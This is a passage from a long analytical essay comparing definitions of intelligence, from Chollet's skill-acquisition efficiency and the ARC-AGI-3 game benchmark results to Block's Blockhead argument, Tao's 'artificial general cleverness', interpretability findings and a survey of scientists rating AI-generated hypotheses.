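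A program without generality can also produce useful and unexpected output. In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that could only play the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished professional players, and it went on to win the game. Some of the best players in the world learned something new about Go from it.

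## Intelligence as the ability to adapt

AlphaGo prepared for Lee Sedol by studying records of expert games and then playing millions more against itself. Lee had become one of the world's strongest players with a tiny fraction of that practice. AlphaGo won, but if intelligence means adaptability, or how quickly and with how few resources a system becomes good at tasks new to it, Lee was probably the more intelligent of the two.

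### Skill divided by its cost

The AI researcher François Chollet gave the best-known version of this definition in 2019, calling a system's intelligence "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". ARC Prize, which he later co-founded, quotes this definition on its website and argues that skill alone can be a misleading measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" it with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

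In slightly simplified notation, Chollet's formula is

*I* = average over tasks *T* of [ *w* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *G* / (*P* + *E*) ], with the sum running over all *C*

- *θ* is the level of skill required at the task, and *w* is how much the evaluator values it.
- *C* is a curriculum, meaning a course of practice that brings the system up to that level, and *p*(*C*) is its probability.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of a solution that the system already has before it starts practising.
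- *E* stands for experience, the relevant information that practice supplies, again as a share of the solution. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again, so a slow learner builds up a large *E*.
- *G* is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that practice doesn't give away. It is zero if the simplest program that does perfectly in practice would also pass the test.

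Suppose Ana and Ben learn the same unfamiliar board game and end up beating the same club players. Let *w* and *θ* be 1, and let *G* be 0.6 for both. Ana has never played anything like it (*P* = 0.1) and needs a few evenings of practice (*E* = 0.5), so she scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. Ben has played a similar game for years (*P* = 0.7), but his teacher has to repeat most points many times (*E* = 2.3), so he scores 0.6/3 = 0.2. A club captain picking a team for this game would have no reason to prefer either player. But the formula rates Ana five times as high, and most people would expect her to cope better with the next unfamiliar game.

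A player whose practice had included every test position would score zero, because *G* would be zero. Stored answers therefore don't raise the score.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet measures the shares by the lengths of shortest programs, which Legg and Hutter also use in their formula for universal intelligence. The evaluator also chooses the tasks and their values, so this definition has the same problem with weights as definitions based on generality.

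*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises a more basic doubt. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. The other doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it is hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. This doubt seems right, because much of what we admire in a doctor who recalls an obscure case report is her knowledge, and the formula counts that against her. A defender of the formula can reply that she is still adapting, since every patient is slightly new.

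### Adapting under scarcity, and adapting faster than people

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. This means the system has limited processing power, must respond in time, and can't choose which problems arrive. Wang makes scarcity part of the definition, whereas Chollet gives a higher score to a system that manages with less. A pocket calculator has a complete method for multiplication and plenty of time to apply it, so it doesn't need intelligence in Wang's sense to multiply.

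Michael Timothy Bennett compared definitions of intelligence in a 2025 overview and also chose adaptation. He describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". The comparison fits because a scientist starts without the answer and has to choose which experiments to run on a limited budget. It is also a demanding standard, since most people adapt well enough to daily life but couldn't run a laboratory.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject generality as a goal. They think people seem general only because we don't notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because much stronger programs are not hard to write. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had objected that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and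 data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They propose aiming for a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited resources does worse when it spreads them over unrelated tasks. For example, they would use one system to predict how proteins fold and another to fold laundry.

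The argument for specialists relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best on every possible problem. But most possible problems have no pattern at all, while the ones people care about share a lot of structure. Language models have become good at both law and programming, which is evidence against the idea that breadth must greatly reduce performance. The definition also still requires generality, because "any task humans can do" is a very wide range, and Goldfeder and colleagues have only changed the requirement from doing those tasks to being able to learn them.

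Speed is also a different measure from Chollet's. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned extremely fast, overtaking the strongest chess program of the day in about four hours, but it needed millions of games against itself to do so. Goldfeder and colleagues welcome this kind of large-scale practice, while Chollet's formula would penalize it. Speed is a useful measure when a good simulator is available and results are needed soon, but the number of attempts matters more when each one costs money or puts a patient at risk.

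They also leave "utility" undefined, saying that the choice hardly affects their argument. But the choice matters to anyone applying the definition, because it determines which tasks outside the human range a system has to learn.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's tests are the most prominent attempt to measure adaptability in language models. In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the fact that objects persist. People and machines should therefore start with similar prior knowledge and see the same few examples, so differences in their results should mostly reflect how well they learn.

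Developers can still prepare a model for this kind of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a model could generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on those that worked. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt had not mentioned it. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, though it can't show how much they raised the score.

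ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The opening level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether a single program could solve two of them and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

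The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. *Schema* (2026), a paper about one of the harnesses built for the games, explains that later levels carry more weight and that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets about a quarter of the credit, so trying things blindly earns almost none.

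The foundation calls counting actions an "opinionated decision", since it could have counted time or computing power instead. Actions are a reasonable choice for comparing people with machines. They correspond fairly well to experience in Chollet's formula, but they don't measure how much time or computing power the thinking takes.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%. ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs and found three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The table shows later scores. The "provider adapter" is a harness that uses the memory features a model's developer has built for it.

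| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported the two earliest scores in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and Faisal (2026) reported the latest in *ARC Prize 2026*. Reports in November had put Fable 5.2 at 79%. Smaller systems have improved too. The team Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 competition, which requires systems to run offline.

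With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Once the leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that models able to finish the games would still need many more actions than people. Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a planned sequence of changes to coloured parts of the game.

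By the measure its designers chose, Astra learned these games better than a typical person. But outsiders can't see what OpenAI trained it on. The format and 25 sample games were public for months, so a developer could have built thousands of similar games for practice. Nothing published shows that OpenAI did this, but if it had, Astra would have been more like Ben than Ana when it entered the test.

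### The model, or the model with its memory?

Astra's two scores come from the same model on the same set of games. OpenAI had identified the likely cause of the difference in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

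Sol's score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and compressed old history instead of deleting it, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol also produced only a sixth as much text, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Astra's results at different settings suggest that memory matters more than the amount of reasoning. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapter, its lowest score was 96.7%. That was with reasoning effort set to "none", where it scored 35.2% on the standard harness. There should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so a usable record of the game so far probably explains much of the gap.

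The adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize defends the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. That is reasonable, but it means the standard harness tests note-taking as well as learning.

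Some harnesses supply much more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. This raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.35% without any change to the model. The score is slightly inflated, because games that scored below 80 were run again at a higher setting and the better score was kept. More importantly, people had worked out in advance how to investigate an unfamiliar game, and the model followed their method.

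Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, would count that against the system. He defines adaptive intelligence by how few settings people have to choose for a system, and he counts even the prompt as one. When developers replace retraining with prompting, he writes, "The human has been moved, not removed." He accepts that no system meets this standard, so it is too strict to apply literally, but it helps with the harness question. Memory that would serve any task equally well can fairly count as part of the system, while a method for solving one kind of task belongs partly to whoever devised it.

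A model can also devise the method itself. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra faced a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat and another to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help. Even so, Astra wrote the right tools for an unfamiliar game itself, which is a form of adaptation.

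In all these cases, playing the game does not change the underlying network. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a freely available model that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent stores confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Everything it learns about a game is either in those files or in the text it is currently reading, so it would have to start again if both were deleted. The model and its record therefore became good at the game together. A model's adaptability is best understood as how well it builds and uses such a record, and any score should come with a description of what the harness let it keep.

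### Did the goal move?

ARC Prize did not treat Astra's near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't capture the complexity or open-endedness of the real world. The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal says it will aim at the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas.

To a sceptic, this looks like the AI effect again. If testers produce a new test every time a model passes one, they may seem to be doing so only to put off calling it intelligent. Musser notes, however, that the leading companies are now trying to erase the boundary between people and machines.

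The foundation can fairly reply that it warned at launch, when every leading model was failing, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also said that the tests measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, which by definition changes as AI improves. ARC-AGI-1 tested whether a system could infer a rule from a few examples, ARC-AGI-2 added rules with several steps, and ARC-AGI-3 added exploring and finding the goal. Chollet's definition of intelligence stayed the same throughout.

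However, this approach limits what the scores can show. The designers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it. A low score shows that they found a weakness, but it is a poor estimate of how well a model adapts in general. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% but could still do a good deal of unfamiliar office work. A high score is more informative because the designers were trying to prevent it.

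A series of tests like this also has no natural end. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The obvious sign of success would be that designers keep looking for a gap without finding one, but they haven't said how long they would have to look. Until they do, people who think AGI has arrived have some reason to complain, even though the goal hasn't changed.

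### How much should learning cost?

Joscha Bach's objection would still apply to a model that scored perfectly on any of these tests. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text, be more compact than a person, and not need vast computing power for even the simplest query.

He is right about the computing power, at least on these games. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Most of that paid for their time, since the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Prices for using a model cover more than electricity, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but hardly enough to remove it.

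Whether the complaint about data holds depends on when we take learning to start. If it starts when Astra opens a new game, the text it was trained on is part of its priors. Chollet's formula counts only the priors relevant to the game, which may be little more than the core knowledge a person also brings, so Astra looks like an excellent learner. If learning starts with the untrained network, all that text counts as experience, and the same system looks very inefficient. Bach is judging the whole process that produced the model, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests the finished model. A similar question arises for people, since evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and it isn't obvious how much of that to count as part of a child's experience.

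Some researchers have tested how little data and computing power the puzzles need. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) used no neural network. Its program searches for short rules that explain the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each.

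These systems show that some puzzles can be solved without internet-scale data or a data centre. But both are narrow, and neither could even read the hydrologist's question. Case and Danger also supplied some of their program's priors by giving it hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge. Nobody has built Bach's compact learner, which would have to combine something like Astra's range with these systems' modest use of data and computing power.

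### Fast learners and useful answers

A model can show adaptability or usefulness without the other. Astra learned the maze game quickly and well, but nobody outside a testing organisation had any use for the result. If a model instead answers the hydrologist by repeating a snowmelt correction from an old engineering manual, it scores almost nothing under Chollet's formula because it has learned nothing. It still does very well under the usefulness-and-novelty criterion if the correction is new to her and works.

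The stored correction stops working if someone builds a dam upstream. No manual describes the altered river, so she needs a model that can work out its behaviour from a few months of readings. Adaptability is valuable to her mainly in such cases, so how much she should pay for it depends on how often her river changes.

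## Intelligence as a matter of mechanism

Under the mechanism criterion, two models may differ in intelligence even if they give the hydrologist the same snowmelt correction in the same words. One could give it because it had memorised the engineering manual, and the other because it had worked out how quickly snow drains into her river.

### A machine with every reply in stock

The philosopher Ned Block made the classic case for this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than some other system. He argued against defining it as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. That definition improves on the Turing test, which relies on judges who may be easy to fool. It also seems to avoid a standard objection to behavioural definitions of mental states, that people can fake those states. An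 actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

Block thought he could describe one. Blockhead, the creature that acts on stored responses, is an extension of this simpler machine, which only types. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite.
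2. In principle, a large team of programmers could list every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might all imagine what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new remark it searches again, using the whole conversation so far.
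4. The machine can therefore respond sensibly to anything anyone types.
5. All it does is search a list, so it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity to respond sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

Most of the disagreement is about step 5. Block defends it by arguing that the programmers deserve the credit for a good reply. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun and put it at that point in that conversation. He still accepts that a programmed machine could be intelligent. If engineers built in general methods of learning and problem solving, the machine would be using its own intelligence, just as we use ours although our parents produced us.

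A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its processing, shows this. The machine wouldn't know this morning's news, because its programmers finished their list long ago. Block argues that this wouldn't reveal a lack of intelligence, since an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either.

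### Why nobody could build it

The obvious objection is that the list would be too long. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

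Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. If someone defined a bachelor as a man who lives alone, we could refute the definition by imagining a husband who lives alone, without having to find one.

Critics who dismiss Block's machine because of its size are requiring an intelligent system to respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. That requirement is about what happens inside the system, so they have accepted Block's main point, perhaps without noticing. Block adds that the requirement is hard to get right. If a system only has to delay the exponential growth long enough to finish a real conversation, a compressed version of his machine might qualify. But people might fail a requirement to avoid that growth altogether, because our brains may only delay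 it too.

The objection does matter in practice. If no list that fits in the universe could sustain an hour of free conversation, then any real system that manages it must produce its replies some other way. Its output is therefore good evidence about its processing, even if intelligence is defined by the processing.

A language model can't be Block's machine, because even a trillion adjustable numbers are far too few to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. But Block also suggested a hybrid that combined a smaller stock of conversations with tricks like those of Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. Eliza looked for keywords and answered with stock phrases, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might get "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" People misread things, get bored and wander off the subject, so the hybrid could match them without being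 perfect. A sceptic could suspect that a language model is a very large hybrid of this kind.

### Tao's "artificial general cleverness"

In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he doubted current tools could achieve genuine artificial general intelligence, but that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He defined general cleverness as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. These means may be random, fallible or reliant on brute-force computation, and they may be impossible to interpret or traceable to similar tricks in the training data. A clever system can still succeed at more and more tasks, particularly when a strict checking procedure filters out its mistakes.

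Tao thinks cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but are much more separate in AI tools. He compares the disappointment of finding out how a model works to that of learning how a magician did a trick. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) quotes a 1948 remark by Turing about much the same reaction. If we can explain and predict what a system does, Turing wrote, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence", so one person may think it intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

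Everything has some mechanism, so if explanations always disappoint us, nothing we understand will ever count as intelligent under any definition based on mechanism. Tao's list has a related weakness. A method may count as mere cleverness because nobody can interpret it or because somebody can trace it to earlier work. A human mathematician's best idea would often fall into one of those groups too, since mathematicians constantly borrow tricks and can't always say where an idea came from. Tao's distinction is more useful as a warning than as a definition, because he doesn't describe the process that would qualify as true intelligence.

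As a practical guide, Tao suggests viewing the tools as a "stochastic generator of sometimes clever - and often useful - thoughts and outputs". This is close to the usefulness-and-novelty criterion, but Tao does not call it "intelligence". A buyer can likewise choose a model for its useful and unexpected output without deciding whether it thinks.

Tao has since become more positive about what the models can do. According to *Terence Tao*, an article on OpenAI's forum (Nicholson, 2026), in 2024 he compared working with one to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". By March 2026 he called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. In September he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which states that language models can now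 solve major open problems in many fields of the subject.

Tao does not withdraw the distinction in any of this. The September declaration describes solving problems as only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Green's *Meet the 'Mozart of maths'* reports that Tao worried in October that AI can answer questions "without any understanding of where the answers come from". Because the distinction concerns how a system solves problems, no number of solved problems would force him to give it up, but he also cannot use it to recognise an intelligent system from its successes.

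The computer scientist Amit Sahai describes the same systems quite differently in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog. He writes that they are "already producing beautiful new ideas", and do far more than calculate impressively or speed through arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. This is one expert's impression, but it is evidence against attributing all their success to brute force. If a model regularly produces beautiful ideas, a sceptic has to explain what is missing from the way it produces them.

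### A script that prints definitions

Brute force can produce something new and useful by accident. Suppose a short script takes a list of 100 properties that a set of points can have and prints every definition of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", where P and Q differ. It would print 9,900 definitions in under a second. Most would be pointless, but some would probably be new and a few might be useful, yet nobody would call the script intelligent.

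A natural reply is that the script leaves the hard part undone. Even if ten of the definitions are good, a mathematician would need 165 hours to check the whole list at a minute per definition. She has to judge what each definition would make easier to prove, and the intelligence lies in that judgment. Block's programmers have a similar job, because a list of all possible conversations is easy to generate but worthless until someone picks out the sensible ones.

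Rapaport describes a real conversation between Eliza and a user pretending to be Hamlet. Eliza happened to repeat an earlier remark when it was relevant to the new topic, and the user replied, "How interesting! I never thought of that!" The remark was both unexpected and useful, but Rapaport thinks we learn more about the user than about Eliza from this reaction.

Selection can't be all there is to intelligence, though, because simple programs can select too. A proof checker follows fixed rules to accept valid proofs and reject the rest. If it were connected to a program that tries every possible string of symbols, it would pick out the proofs without any insight, but only after an enormous number of failures. A system that proposes five definitions, two of them good, has done nearly all the selecting that the script left to the mathematician.

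Users can measure this from the outside by counting a system's failures as well as its successes. The script therefore refutes a careless version of the usefulness-and-novelty criterion, one based only on the best results, but it doesn't prove that anyone must look inside the system. Even a high success rate doesn't show whose judgment produced the successes. A program that copied definitions from a good textbook would succeed every time, because the people who wrote the textbook had already rejected the bad ones. Requiring novelty excludes an exact copy, but not necessarily a textbook definition with one condition changed.

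### Choosing the problem

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the important work comes before there are any options to select from. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that nobody can test for general intelligence the way they would test software. He says scientists notice a problem, guess at explanations, then criticise and test their guesses, rather than extracting theories from data. In his view, we know that people are general intelligences because we can tell the story of how they did this.

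That is why the model's account of its work, including why it chose the problem, matters in the quantum gravity test that Deutsch accepted from Sam Altman in 2025. A correct theory alone would not show whether somebody had given the model the problem and let it search until something worked.

Deutsch's standard seems too strict if it means that a thinker must always choose her own problem. The Fields medallists' declaration mentions that mathematicians often suggest problems to their students, and a student who solves one has surely done some thinking. She still has to choose subproblems, such as a special case to try first, and so does a model working alone for hours.

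A model's story about how it did its work is also output, and may not match what it did. Rapaport describes how the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation. It gave the sensible answer that the person had a female name. Rapaport asks whether this was the real reason or a rationalisation after the event, like those of some patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, who confidently explain actions whose real cause they don't know. Anyone applying Deutsch's test would need records of the model's work to compare with its story.

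### Right answers from wrong rules

Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers who design better tests can learn a good deal about how a model reaches its answers. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which introduces an interview with her, asks whether a language model reasons as people do or only produces text that looks like reasoning. The answer affects what we can trust a model to do and how closely we need to supervise it.

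Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine, partly because he could perform without his trainer. By 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had shown that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse stopped tapping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. Pfungst discovered this mechanism entirely from behaviour, by changing conditions that shouldn't matter to an animal that could count.

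Mitchell's group did something similar with ConceptARC, a simpler set of coloured-grid puzzles in which each task is about one basic concept, such as "inside" and "outside". As she explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, they asked OpenAI's o3 and two other leading models of the time to solve each puzzle and state the rule. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

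For example, people saw one puzzle as being about horizontal and vertical shapes. o3 ignored orientation and stated a rule that didn't fit the examples, but it got the right grid by luck, so a score based only on correct grids would have given it full credit. Google's Gemini relied on the numbers that stood for the colours, though these numbers were only a code for presenting the puzzle as text.

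A model's stated rule could be a rationalisation, as Rapaport worries. Mitchell's evidence against this is that the rule almost always matched the grid the model produced, even when both were wrong. Checking the rules also showed that models given the puzzles as images sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid, so their answers made their reasoning look worse than it was. The percentages are from 2025 and are probably a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the method still works for newer ones.

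### What researchers have found inside

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a network to find out how it arrives at an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal representation of Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced that change, so the model was combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step one, so the answer was partly memorised.

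Addition was similarly mixed. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to recall that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5, which together gave 95. It had memorised the small step and could reuse it, as a child can use 6 plus 9 to add larger numbers. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. This explanation was plausible but wrong, which is the problem with relying on a model's own account in Deutsch's test.

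Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), separated the two kinds of processing by removing the parts of models' weights that mattered for reciting particular passages but did little across the training text as a whole. The models largely lost the ability to recite memorised text. They also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but mostly kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text.

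These results count against the idea that language models only look things up. They also show that the same model can compute some answers and recall others, and sometimes does both in a single reply. Both studies used models much weaker than today's, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody can yet use these methods to trace how a model produces a long mathematical proof.

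### Nobody inspects a colleague's brain

Rapaport objects that we respond to what people say and do, without checking how their neurons fire to decide whether they are intelligent. He thinks we should treat language models the same way. He accepts that internal processing exists and is worth studying. But he says that if a system's output meets a demanding expert's standard for every feature of intelligence, then whatever produced it was good enough, even if it was what Turing called "donkey work".

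He is right that it would be unfair to require models to pass an inspection that no person has ever had to pass. It would also be unfair to require them to think the way humans do. Block himself imagines meeting Martians who write for our journals and make enjoyable films, and then learning that their minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that they weren't intelligent.

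But we do withdraw credit from people when we learn how they did something. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are playing each other, and he got even this idea from a comic book. Seeing both boards is enough to make us stop admiring his chess, without a scan of his brain.

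We can skip even that check with most people, because we know a lot about how people work. Someone who can explain a proof in her own words can usually apply it to a slightly different problem, and she can't have memorised a million other problems. An examiner who still has doubts can question her. Turing pointed out that oral examinations are used to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Examiners need to ask a language model more questions, because they know much less about how it works and it was trained on far more text than any student has read.

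## Can novelty and usefulness be judged reliably?

An oral examiner usually knows the right answers in advance, but someone judging a new idea has to decide whether anybody has had it before and whether it will work, often when nobody has tried it.

The four definitions of intelligence differ greatly in how much they depend on such judgments. An evaluator can count the kinds of task a model does well, or measure how quickly it learns an unfamiliar game, without asking whether its output was new. A definition based on useful work requires only a judgment of usefulness. The usefulness-and-novelty criterion requires both judgments for every answer, so it can't rank models if either is unreliable.

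### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own puzzles

Scientists already working on a problem are probably the best judges of ideas about it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, therefore asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. They started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication), mostly in biology and medicine, with the rest in social science and chemistry. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. Bao and colleagues removed text that revealed the paper's answer, then had 26 models propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

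Each author received five hypotheses about their own puzzle. They rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, the probability that it was true and their willingness to pursue it. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Authors' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended mostly on how probable they thought it was. In the statistical model, probability had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Authors were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel, and they rated them as more probable and more feasible.

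This preference for probable ideas is understandable, since a biologist may have to spend a grant and two years testing the hypothesis she picks. It was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive, and weakest in social science. Highly cited scientists were less willing than other scientists to pursue the models' hypotheses, although they rated them as no less novel, feasible or probable.

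All the participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so some of their reluctance may have been a reaction to the source. More importantly, nobody tested the hypotheses, so the ratings are only well-informed people's predictions of usefulness and could be wrong.

The study also found that models rarely propose one kind of unexpected idea, the null hypothesis that an expected effect doesn't exist. Authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often than that. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. Models that reason before answering did well in other respects, and their hypotheses were as varied as the authors'.

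Bao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 39 million abstracts from medicine and social science. The share without a null statement had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing is consistent with researchers adopting this pattern from the models, but it can't show that AI caused the change.

### What this does to a product of the two

Simonton's formula and similar ones multiply usefulness by a measure of novelty or surprise, which differs from what scientists want. Suppose an author rates two equally feasible hypotheses, one safe and one bold. She gives the safe one 3 for novelty and 8 for probability, and the bold one 7 for novelty and 5 for probability. If probability stands in for usefulness, the bold hypothesis scores 35 and the safe one 24.

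She will probably be more willing to pursue the safe one. If we read the coefficients as points of willingness per point of rating, the bold hypothesis gains 4 × 0.12 = 0.48 for its novelty but loses 3 × 0.31 = 0.93 for its lower probability. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the product is higher for the idea that would be more impressive if it worked, while her willingness depends on which idea she would risk her time on.

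An idea's usefulness can't be judged until someone tries it. If scientists mostly try probable and familiar ideas, evaluators will get good data on ideas that are too expected to score highly and very little on the unexpected ones that could. A model might make many brilliant but implausible suggestions and get no credit because nobody tested them.

Multiplying utility by novelty also means that the less reliable measurement limits how precise the score can be. If an evaluator knows an answer's utility to within about 10% but its novelty only to within about 50%, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by about 51%. Measuring utility perfectly would only reduce that to 50%.

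### Language models as judges

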